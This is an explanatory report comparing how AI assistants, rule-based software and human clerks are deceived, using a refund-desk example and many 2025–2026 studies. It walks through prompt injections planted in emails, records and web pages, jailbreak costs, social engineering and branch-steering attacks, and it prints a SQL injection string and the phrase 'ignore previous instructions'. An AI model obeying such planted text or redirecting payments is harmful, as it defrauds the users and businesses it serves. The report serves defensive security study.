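# Are AI assistants easier or harder to fool than conventional software and human staff?

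## What does it mean to fool software, a person or an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer requests in ordinary language, and it may also use tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. Companies increasingly give these assistants work once done by human staff or by conventional software, which means programs that follow rules people wrote and accept input only in the forms their code provides for. Attackers have long exploited flaws in software code and used social engineering against staff, which means deceiving a person into giving access, money or information. Because an assistant is a program that takes instructions much as a member of staff does, attackers can use both methods against it, along with some newer ones.

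In this report, an attacker has fooled a system, whether a program or a person, when the system does something its owner would have forbidden had the owner known the facts. This definition excludes errors that no attacker caused, such as an assistant misreading an order number, even though they may harm the owner just as much.

### One refund desk, run three ways

Suppose a shop takes refund requests through a web page. The customer types an order number and picks a reason from a list. The code checks that the order exists, that it was delivered within the last thirty days and that the shop hasn't already refunded it, then refunds the card used to pay. Later the shop replaces the page with a clerk, who reads letters, answers the phone, looks up orders and pays refunds at her own discretion within a written policy. Later still, it replaces the clerk with an AI assistant, which receives the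 same policy as text, chats with customers, reads their attachments and has tools to open order records and send payments.

Developers and researchers use nearly the same example. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent, an assistant that acts through tools, to a support worker who can issue refunds and gift cards and whose employer expects some customers to mislead him. In this comparison, the employer does not rely on the worker's judgement alone, but also uses fixed software to limit how much he can pay out. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a similar support desk with a written policy, a customer database and 33 tools, and uses a second language model to play dishonest customers.

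### Lies, commands, persuasion and planted instructions

The simplest way to cheat the desk is to submit a false claim in the correct form. A customer whose parcel arrived in good order picks "arrived damaged" from the list. Every field holds a permitted value, so the claim passes the checks and the software pays. The software has worked as its programmers intended, but they gave it no way to inspect the parcel. A clerk or an assistant given the same lie can ask for a photograph or look into the customer's history, but an assistant may not do so. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models as personal assistants with simulated payment, shopping and messaging apps. On the Chinese-language tasks, the models carried out, on average, only about 14.5% of the checks that the attacker's claims called for.

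A system can also treat data as a command. On a carelessly programmed web page, a customer can type into the order-number box a string of characters that the database runs as an instruction, which may reveal or change other people's orders. Competent programming prevents this. A clerk who finds "approve every refund today" in a complaint letter is unlikely to mistake it for an instruction from her manager. The assistant is more vulnerable than either because its model receives the policy, the customer's message and the order record as one run of text. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the model has no inherent way to tell data from instructions in that text.

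Persuasion and impersonation work on anyone or anything that can respond to a story. Suppose a caller says that she is the customer's daughter, that he is in hospital and that the money must go to a different card today. A web page with no field for a different card can't grant her request, but a clerk or an AI assistant may well agree to it. The simulated customers of Hashemi Rad and colleagues used similar tactics: urgency, claims of authority, supposed approval from an earlier agent and threats to go to the manager. In one scenario, the customer wants a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the approval that the policy requires. The assistant has access to that rule throughout, so giving way would mean breaking an explicit instruction, not exploiting a gap in the policy.

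The person at the desk may also be honest. Suppose a customer attaches an email from the courier as proof of damage, not knowing that someone else has hidden a line in it telling any AI assistant to send the refund to another account. For a clerk, the nearest equivalent is a forged memo from head office. OpenAI reports that early attacks of this kind were bare commands in a web page, but that the most effective ones increasingly resemble social engineering. It cites a 2025 case that outside researchers found in ChatGPT, in which an email written like routine office business claimed that the assistant had authority to collect an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. The email worked in half of the tests, but all the tests used the same user request, so the figure applies only to that email and that request.

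| Way of fooling the desk | Web form | Clerk | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed lie | Yes, wherever the code cannot check the claim | Yes | Yes |
| Data treated as a command | Only through a flaw in the code | Hardly ever | Yes |
| Persuasion or impersonation | No, though a stolen order number works as a well-formed lie | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions from a third party | Only through a flaw in the code | Yes, as a forged memo or email | Yes, in anything it reads |

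The rows overlap. A hidden line in a courier's email is data that the assistant treats as a command, and if the line claims to come from the shop's management, it is also impersonation. The assistant has a yes in every row, but that doesn't show how often it is fooled. A clerk who believes every hospital story will lose more money than an assistant that is open to four kinds of deception but rarely falls for any of them.

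### How an assistant learns to refuse

A language model computes which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next in a text. The program adds a token and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across enormous amounts of internet text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes the usual next steps in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Developers train the model further on a smaller set of good answers. Then people compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to score new ones, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers score well. During these later stages, developers reward the model for refusing forbidden requests. The model therefore has a trained tendency to refuse, but no line of code blocks the request. The tendency may fail if a request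 arrives in a form that the refusal training did not cover but that the model can still process.

For that reason, developers and operators add safeguards around the model. Filters, often language models themselves, check the model's inputs and outputs. Monitoring systems log conversations so that staff can spot an attack in progress and ban the account behind it. NIST cautions that attackers can fool the filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards, in which case the two together give less protection than two independent layers would. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for security, also counts refusal training as a safeguard in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It helps to distinguish refusal training from filters because a shop that rents a model can put a filter in front of it but usually has little say in how the developer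 trained it to refuse.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most published attacks on assistants are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is input from a user that gets an assistant to give help its developer has forbidden. For example, someone might persuade the shop's refund assistant to explain how to make a weapon. Any harm falls on people other than the user. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user, as with the hidden line in the courier's email. The user is usually the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into handing over passwords, with the assistant in the place of the person who reads the email.

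Security writers do not all use the words this way. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), part of a widely used list of security risks in language-model applications, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) had already objected to this usage in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". NIST distinguishes attacks by the attacker's position. It calls an attack by the main user a "direct prompting attack", of which the jailbreak is one kind, and an attack through outside material "indirect prompt injection".

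The narrower usage is helpful in practice because it separates attacks that need different responses. Banning the account makes sense after a jailbreak, because the account belongs to the attacker, but after a prompt injection it would punish the customer who has just lost a refund.

The caller with the hospital story fits neither term well. She is the user, as in a jailbreak, but she wants a payment, and the victim is the shop (or the real customer, if she is impersonating one). NIST's broader category covers her because it includes users who manipulate an assistant's tools. In everyday terms, she is using social engineering on a machine. Tests that count only forbidden answers would not measure this kind of attack.

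### Why "easier to fool" has no single answer

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put input into it; NIST's glossary entry *attack surface* also includes points where an attacker can extract data. The web form's attack surface is a couple of fields and a button, while the assistant's is the chat window plus every attachment, order note and web page it reads. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. In *TACT-Bench*, for instance, the attacker is a customer who can only type messages and sees neither the policy nor the tools, and the shop's own systems are trustworthy. An attack success rate is the share of attack goals, or of single attempts, in a test that a person or program judges to have succeeded.

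A low rate of being fooled can come from good judgement or from refusing nearly everyone. A study by He and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 refused 45% of honest requests from genuine contacts, a problem called over-refusal. A refund desk with this problem would be hard to cheat but of little use to customers with valid claims.

Changing the kind of deception can reverse which model is easier to fool, even on the same tasks. He and colleagues had a model play an attacker who could reach the assistant only through messages, and counted an attack as successful when it led to an unauthorised transfer or a leak of sensitive information. On the Chinese tasks, attacks using only persuasion and impersonation succeeded against GPT-6 in 16.9% of cases and against Claude Opus 4.6 in 35.0%. When the attacker's messages also included commands aimed at the assistant, the rate rose to 42.5% for GPT-6 but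 fell to 15.6% for Opus 4.6, apparently because the crude commands made it more cautious. The rate for GPT-5.4 with an added safety prompt, which had looked almost impossible to fool with persuasion alone, went from 0.6% to 45.0%. Results also differed by language. Without the safety prompt or the added commands, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 18.1% of the Chinese tasks and 43.1% of the English ones, which the researchers had written separately to suit local habits and institutions.

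The attacker's method makes a similar difference. In Hashemi Rad and colleagues' simulated shop, Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 11.8% of episodes when the dishonest customer had a goal and the relevant facts but no prescribed strategy. It failed in 28.2% when the customer had a worked-out story and a series of tactics to try after each refusal. In a related set of tasks, where the customer completed a genuine, unrelated errand before starting the attack in the same conversation, it failed in 42.2%. All six assistants in the study did worse after the errand. The failures include episodes in which the assistant resisted the fraud but then did not complete the legitimate request that followed, so the rise from one method to the next is better evidence than any single figure.

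Persistence also matters, because a program that can send messages all night can make use of a trick that works once in a hundred tries, while a clerk would remember the face of someone who kept trying it at the counter. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most forbidden requests in a domain without a redesign for each. For Grok 4.5, $58 bought an attack that worked across every domain in the test. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000. These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort of his own. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models.

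## How is conventional software fooled, and can assistants be repaired the same way?

The refund page keeps its orders in a database and looks them up in SQL, a language for storing and retrieving records. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a command into the order-number box and the database runs it. Programmers have a reliable fix for this, which raises the question of whether the same fix could work for AI assistants.

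### How an order number becomes a command

Suppose a customer types 1042. The careless program builds its command by joining pieces of text: a fixed beginning, then whatever the customer typed, then a closing quotation mark. The database receives this line:

```
SELECT item, price FROM orders WHERE order_number = '1042'
```

The database parses the line as SQL. SELECT and WHERE are part of the command, and quotation marks show where a piece of data starts and ends. The database finds order 1042 and returns it.

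Another customer types `1042' OR '1'='1`. The program joins the pieces exactly as before, and the database receives:

```
SELECT item, price FROM orders WHERE order_number = '1042' OR '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark the customer typed ends the data early, so the database reads OR as part of the command. It returns every order whose number is 1042 or for which 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the customer sees everybody's orders. The database has worked correctly. It received a valid line of SQL, and nothing in that line marks which characters came from the programmer and which from the customer.

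A parameterised query keeps the two apart. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the order number will go:

```
SELECT item, price FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?
```

The database reads this first and establishes that it must compare the order-number column with one value. It receives the value only after that. If the value is `1042' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for an order with that whole string as its number, finds none and returns nothing. The quotation mark after 1042 has no effect because the database has already finished reading the command.

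The programmer did not have to foresee this input. A filter that deleted quotation marks would have stopped it too, but would have missed attacks that use other characters and mangled the name of every customer called O'Brien. The parameterised query works for all values, including ones no attacker has thought of yet. A reviewer can also confirm the repair by reading the code: she finds each place where the program sends a command and checks that it joins no customer text into it. Software can do much of this search for her. (Placeholders stand only for values, so a page that lets customers choose which column to sort by needs a fixed list of permitted columns as well.)

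Developers have used similar repairs against other attacks that turn data into commands. In cross-site scripting, for instance, a comment on a web page runs as code in other visitors' browsers. Developers contained it by converting the comment's special characters so that browsers display them as plain text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, sum up the history of these repairs as "detection lost and structure won", meaning that keeping data separate from commands worked better than trying to recognise malicious input.

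No repair of this kind checks whether the data is true, so a well-formed lie still works.

### The inherently confusable deputy

In a post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns developers against treating prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection. A SQL database carries out instructions and stores or compares data, so a programmer can enforce the difference between the two. A language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train it to prioritize its instructions, mark outside text as data or scan that text for attacks, but all of these methods try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it can undermine developers' precautions.

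Narisetty and colleagues attribute the difference to grammar. A database can separate code from data because SQL has a grammar that distinguishes them. English has no such grammar. The same words, "send the refund to this account", are an instruction in the shop's policy but evidence in a customer's letter.

David C suggests an older type of flaw, the confused deputy, as a better comparison. A deputy is a program with more authority than the person who asks it for something, and it is confused when that person gets it to use the authority for his own ends. In the usual textbook example, a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the billing file, because it has to record charges, but ordinary users don't. A user asks the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler uses its own permission to overwrite everyone's bills.

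Designers can fix this in a compiler by making it use the user's permission whenever it writes to a file the user has named. This works because ordinary code can track whose request it is carrying out. An assistant at the refund desk has the shop's permission to pay, and an attacker hides a line in a courier's email to try to get it to use that permission. Its model can't reliably tell who asked for what, because all the requests arrive in one run of text. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

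He therefore advises limiting what a confused assistant can do. He borrows a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. While the refund assistant is processing the courier's email, it should have only the powers the shop would give the courier, which don't include paying refunds. He adds that if a business can't accept the remaining risk, the job may not be a good use for a language model.

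### Why training against one wording leaves others open

A developer who learns of an attack can block its wording or train the model to refuse it. David C warns against blocking, since there are endless ways to rephrase a command such as "ignore previous instructions". Training works better, because a model that has learned to refuse a hundred attacks will usually refuse many similar ones. But nobody can say how different an attack must be before the model stops refusing it. Narisetty and colleagues describe another team's tests of twelve published defences, most of which had reportedly stopped almost all attacks. By adapting the attack to each defence, that team got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

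Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that this gap can't be closed from inside the model. They define a property that a secure assistant should have, which is that two pieces of outside text with the same meaning lead it to the same decision about whether to refuse, call a tool or save something to memory. For example, a request in plain English and the same request in a simple code should get the same answer.

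Their argument begins with the way a model turns text into numbers. It converts each token into a list of numbers, and a given token gets the same list wherever it came from, so "refund" in the shop's policy and "refund" in a stranger's email start out identical. Now imagine an ideal observer who sees only such numbers and must guess whether they came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate he can reach is

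½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the numbers from the two sources follow the same pattern to 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 he is still wrong 5% of the time, and he is never wrong only if TV is exactly 1. The untrusted numbers also feed into the calculation that decides whether to call a tool. And since developers can train on only a finite set of examples, they can't certify that the model will treat an endless set of rewordings alike.

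The proof is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Pant and colleagues assume, without showing it, that trusted and untrusted text still overlap once the model has begun combining each word with its surroundings. The theorem's test also requires perfection, so a model that errs once in a billion attempts fails it, as does one that errs half the time. A human clerk would fail it too, because the phrasing of a request affects how people respond. The contrast with code is the useful part, because a reviewer can read a parameterised query and know how it will treat every possible input, while a developer can only try inputs on a model and count the failures.

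### Known flaws that nobody has fixed

Conventional software took a long time to repair. SQL injection has been public knowledge for nearly thirty years. According to David C, it peaked around 2010, more than a decade after it was first described, and became rare on websites only after years of leaks had led to safer defaults. Programmers did not always use the repair they had, and they can still reintroduce the flaw on any new page by joining user input to the query text.

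Some flaws have never had such a neat fix. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends more data than a program has room for, and the excess ends up where the computer expects code. Pant and colleagues describe roughly three decades of partial defences, including bounds checks, memory protection that stops data from running as code, and newer programming languages that rule the error out.

Software flaws also account for a growing share of real breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of the breaches in the company's annual study began when an attacker exploited a software vulnerability. The figure was 20% the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords and other credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years.

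Slow patching accounts for much of this. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the 13,000 organisations in the study had completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon blames the number of new vulnerabilities, which AI is likely to increase. The data end in October 2025, so they don't cover the industry-wide shake-up that Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* says followed the release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model.

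The 31% is a share of successful breaches rather than the chance that an attack on a program will work, so it can't be compared with an attack success rate for an assistant. It also covers every kind of vulnerability, not just SQL injection. It does show that software with a known repair can stay open to attack for months. Installing the patch closes that flaw, but no patch for a language model does the same for prompt injection.

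### Putting the boundary outside the model

If the model can't keep instructions and data apart, ordinary code around it might be able to. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Each design restricts what the assistant can do.

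The strictest design makes the assistant work almost like a web form. The model reads the customer's message and picks from a fixed list of actions, such as fetching a link to the last order or pointing to the password page. The results never go back to the model, so an instruction planted in an order record can't reach it. A looser design has the model list its steps before it reads anything from outside, then restricts it to those steps. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and email the boss. A line planted in a calendar entry can't add a third step, though it can change what the email says.

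Willison proposed another arrangement in 2023, in which one model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second model reads untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, which develops this idea into a full system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works.

Take the customer who asks for a refund on order 1042 and attaches an email from the courier as proof. CaMeL's planning model sees the request but not the email, and writes a short program along these lines:

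```
order = get_order("1042")
damaged = ask_reader("Does this email confirm damage?", attachment)
if damaged: pay_refund(order, order.card)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. At the second line it passes the email to the reading model, which can answer only yes or no here. If the email contains a hidden line telling any assistant to send the money to another account, the reading model may be completely fooled, but it has no payment tool and nowhere to put an account number. The interpreter still takes the card from the shop's own order record, because the plan, like the command in a parameterised query, was complete before the data arrived.

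This separation is not enough when the plan needs a detail from an untrusted source. Suppose the shop's accountant asks the assistant to pay the courier's latest invoice. The plan is correct, but the account number has to come from an email that an attacker may have written. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and anything the interpreter computes from that value inherits the label. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the labels and allows or denies the call. A shop might allow payments only to account numbers from its own records.

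Security engineers call the first of these protections control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines an assistant as having it if its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text may decide which branch of the plan the assistant takes, as the yes or no does above, but it can't add a branch. The guarantee holds however easily the reading model is fooled, and a reviewer can check it in the interpreter's code. Pant and colleagues exempt such systems from their proof because the model no longer decides alone whether to use a tool.

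### What the boundary costs

A website loses no functionality by using parameterised queries, because an order-number field never needs to contain commands. But people ask assistants to act on what they read. "Do everything on the to-do list Anna sent me" is a reasonable request, and a planner that never sees Anna's email can't work out the steps.

Most measurements of this drawback use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks into which researchers plant injections. CaMeL's own 2025 results, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, show that OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of the tasks with the defence and 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens with it. Tests in 2026 found a larger drawback. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on fifteen models that anyone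 can download, thirteen of them small. *SPA* (2026) measured a related system that also plans first and labels its data.

| System and test | Tasks completed without the checks | Tasks completed with them | Successful attacks with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, o3, as cited by Narisetty and colleagues | 84% | 77% | None within its threat model |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2, banking only (*The LLMbda Calculus*) | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
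| CaMeL, 15 open models (Xu and colleagues) | 59.4% | 24.9% | 20 of 13,935 |
| Related system (*SPA*) | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0 of 949 |

The rows don't share a baseline. Xu and colleagues compare CaMeL with an assistant that has no defence. The tests in *The LLMbda Calculus* and *SPA* keep the planning step in both columns and switch off only the labels and policies, so each part's contribution is visible. With its policies off, CaMeL on GPT-5.2 let through one attack in 240 completed runs. *SPA*'s system without its label checks let through four in 949. On these tests, planning before reading accounted for nearly all the protection. The label checks stopped the last few attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. About two-thirds of the banking attacks failed because they needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call.

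The labels may still be useful, because AgentDojo's attacks are a fixed list, and an attacker who knew that nothing checked the data would target the details inside the plan. Narisetty and colleagues raise this objection about the whole field, where most of the headline results for these designs come from attacks that existed before the defence did. The twelve broken defences had looked strong on the same kind of test. In a small trial, Narisetty and colleagues attacked a different design, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they had adapted to it succeeded 2.6% of the time. That is mildly encouraging, but they used one weak model and one handwritten attack.

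The amount of usefulness lost also depends on the model. Many of the small models in Xu and colleagues' study could not write a program that ran, and one of them failed in 68% of its episodes. Designs that ask the assistant's model to write its own permissions had the opposite problem. Tasks ran more often under Progent, but mistakes in the permissions let attacks through on fourteen of the fifteen models.

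Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, think the usual comparison is unfair to assistants that label their data and check actions against policies. An undefended assistant scores well in tests because it acts without asking anyone, whereas real products often ask a person to approve risky steps. They therefore count approvals. An assistant with labelled data needs approval only for actions its policies can't clear, and even a basic version cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 on AgentDojo with no loss in completed tasks. Their own design, Prudentia, can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user confirms the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This suits an office assistant with an attentive user, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve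 unsafe actions.

Other successors to CaMeL from 2026 try to reduce its drawbacks in code. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents Randori, an assistant that tests its plan on invented data until the plan works, and only then acts on the real account. Its planning model may also mark particular pieces of untrusted data as acceptable for a particular step before it reads anything from outside. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's share, and across three models it let through two attacks in 1,296 runs. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the first tool runs, so a shop could require that every large refund have a manager's approval earlier in the plan. If a plan breaks the rule, the checker returns an example of the violation, and the model tries again.

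CapLite, designed by Xu and colleagues, most closely resembles the parameterised query. The model commits to every payment, message or other change before it reads any outside data. Code then carries out each change only if the recipient, amount or other deciding detail appears in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. CapLite completed 28.1% of the harmless tasks, only slightly more than CaMeL, but used less than a fifth as many tokens.

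### Where data still gets through

All these designs treat the user's instructions as trusted. That suits an assistant that reads its owner's email, but at a public refund desk the user may be a thief. CaMeL would treat instructions from the caller with the hospital story as trusted. A policy could still block refunds to any card except the one on the order, as the web form does, but that is an ordinary business rule that would work equally well without CaMeL.

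The mistake behind SQL injection, joining data into a command, can also occur when one assistant writes a request to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three assistants, each protected by CaMeL's planning step, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The assistant in charge obtained the records from a second assistant, pasted the summary into a written request and passed it to a third, which sends messages. A line planted in the records had been harmless data until then, but the third assistant received it as part of its instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair sends instructions and data between assistants through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each assistant and 0.0% with the separate channels.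 *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a similar flaw inside CaMeL's interpreter, where inserting an untrusted value into longer text could remove the value's untrusted label. Programmers can fix both flaws because both are in ordinary code.

Simplified versions of CaMeL may not protect at all. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection, tested a defence that kept CaMeL's policy fixed in advance but left out its interpreter and its separate reading model. This defence did not measurably reduce successful attacks. The result applies only to that adaptation, but an operator who buys a product "based on CaMeL" would want to know which parts it includes.

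Assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. A policy can refer to a tool that sends money, because the tool always does the same thing. But a click might log in, delete a file or open a hostile site, depending on what is under the pointer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every situation it predicted, which took about forty branches per plan, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a set of realistic desktop tasks. It was also vulnerable to an attack they call branch steering. Plans for web tasks usually include a step that closes the cookie notice, so an attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The assistant follows its plan, clicks on the fake notice and lands on the attacker's site.

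The two attacks that got past Randori worked the same way. The user asks the assistant to pay a bill in a text file, but the attacker has replaced the bill with his own, and the assistant pays the account listed there. One of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case, and its developers place it outside their threat model. Labels could stop the attack only by barring the assistant from paying any bill that arrives in a file, which would also block the user's request. Something has to read the bill and notice that it looks wrong if the assistant is to catch the fraud and still pay genuine bills. Without that check, the assistant has the same weakness as the refund form and pays any false claim that is correctly formatted.

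## How do assistants compare with human staff?

Clerks used to be the ones who noticed when a bill looked wrong, so they are the natural standard for an assistant that takes over their job. Clerks make mistakes too, and the best measurements of how often people do so come from phishing exercises, in which an employer sends its own staff harmless imitations of fraudulent emails and records who falls for them.

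### How often staff take the bait

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company from July 2019 to October 2020. They ranged from accountants and IT staff to shop workers and logistics team leaders who rarely use a computer. During the study, the company sent each employee eight fake emails at random times, such as a parcel notice with an attachment or a request to check a password. Employees knew that the company ran such exercises, but not that researchers were studying this one.

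They clicked on 5.67% of the emails. In 4.14% of cases they also typed a password into the fake website or enabled macros (small programs) in an attachment.

The same results look much worse when counted by person. By the end, 32.1% of the employees had clicked at least once and 25.4% had taken one of the dangerous steps. Both counts are correct. If everyone had the same 5.67% chance of clicking on each email, about 37% would click at least once in eight emails. The real share is a little lower because some people clicked repeatedly, including one employee who fell for six of the eight.

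The 5.67% figure also understates how often people click when working unaided, because two-thirds of the employees saw a warning banner above the fake emails. The third who saw no banner clicked on about 10% of the emails, a rate calculated from Lain and colleagues' counts.

A newer trial found more failures. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe ten fake phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, over eight months. TechSpot dates the trial to 2023. According to SC Magazine UK's *Research*, 56% of the staff clicked on at least one malicious link, more than a quarter failed at least twice, and one person fell for every test. The hospital staff each received two more emails than the people in Lain and colleagues' study, and the emails were different, so the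 gap between 56% and 32% doesn't show that hospital staff are more gullible. Even within Lain and colleagues' study, far more people fell for some of the fake emails than for others.

We can learn little from either study about the caller with the hospital story. Lain and colleagues' emails imitated mass mailings, not messages written for one victim. The company had planned a ninth email that imitated CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused too much confusion among staff. Employers can't easily test staff with the most personal kinds of deception without disrupting their work, so the published rates cover kinds that are easier to test.

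### Training does little, but warnings help

Most large employers respond to phishing with training. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between recently completing the annual security course and falling for a fake email. They also tested embedded training, which shows people a lesson as soon as they fall for one. Slashdot reports that the researchers randomly assigned staff to five groups, each of which saw something different after a failure. Witts, who covered the team's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, reports an average improvement of 1.7%.

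In Lain and colleagues' study, embedded training appeared to do harm. Half of the employees saw a training page if they took a dangerous step, and that half clicked on 3,593 emails in total, while the other half clicked on 3,087. One possible reason is that the page reassured people. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, though only 151 people completed the questionnaire. Reading the page was also optional, so the result may not hold for compulsory lessons.

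The warning banners worked much better. Employees without them clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group with a short banner clicked 1,427 times. A longer banner that listed the email's suspicious features did not do statistically significantly better than the short one. Some of this benefit may be artificial, because the company put the banners only on its own fakes, so an employee who had failed once might have learned that a banner meant a test.

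### The same web page for people and assistants

These figures can't be compared directly with an assistant's, because nobody gave an assistant the same inbox. The closest comparisons use dark patterns, which are features of a web page built to steer visitors into something they don't want. A shop might tick the box for an extended warranty in advance, or hide the button that declines a subscription behind a second menu. A dark pattern isn't quite fraud, since the website is the shop it claims to be. But three research teams have shown the same pages to people and to assistants that operate a browser.

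In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) added dark patterns to 55 live shopping, travel and media websites as each page loaded. They tested five assistants and 29 people, who believed they were taking part in a study of online shopping. People fell for 32.5% of the dark patterns and the assistants for 31.7% to 37.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. The dark patterns were convincing enough that 25 of the 29 people thought they belonged to the websites.

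*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested people and assistants on 16 purpose-built websites, each with one kind of dark pattern. Twenty-two people each attempted half of the tasks alone and, averaged over the tasks, fell for 28% of the tricks. Assistants that combined a general-purpose model with browser software did slightly worse. The versions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six of the 16. OpenAI's Operator, which was made for this kind of work, fell for none, although in five tasks it avoided the trick only by stopping to ask its user.

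Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found a far larger gap between assistants and people. They used 600 tasks on model-generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real websites, and recruited 200 people. On the generated sites, people fell for 31.0% of the dark patterns (designs that trick users), while the six assistants fell for 59.6% to 78.5%. Every assistant completed nearly all of the same tasks when the dark patterns were removed, so the dark patterns caused the failures.

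| Test | People who fell for the trick | Assistants that fell for it |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, altered live websites | 32.5% | 31.7% to 37.6% |
| Tang and colleagues, 16 purpose-built websites | 28% | 0 to 6 tasks of 16 (five assistants) |
| Cuvin and colleagues, generated websites | 31.0% | 59.6% to 78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, copies of real websites | 33.4% | 55.0% to 71.4% |

The people in these tests were not typical staff. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study had a median age of 25, were well educated and shopped online every week. Research cited in the study finds that older and less educated people are easier to fool. The study also tested people on each type of trick only a few dozen times, too few to rule out a modest difference between people and assistants.

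### Why the tests disagree about assistants

People fell for about three in ten tricks in every study. The results for assistants differ between studies, even when the model is the same. With GPT-5, an assistant fell for 31.7% of Guo and colleagues' tricks and 70.8% of Cuvin and colleagues' generated ones. The two teams used different software to connect the model to the browser, which could explain some of the difference. But when Cuvin and colleagues tested Browser Use, the software Guo and colleagues had used, with OpenAI's o3 model, the assistant still fell for 59.6%.

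The kind of trick seems to matter more. In all three tests, boxes and extras that the website had selected in advance fooled people more than half the time, and most assistants at least as often. In Guo and colleagues' test, people failed to deselect the unwanted option in 56% of cases and the assistants in 63% to 87%.

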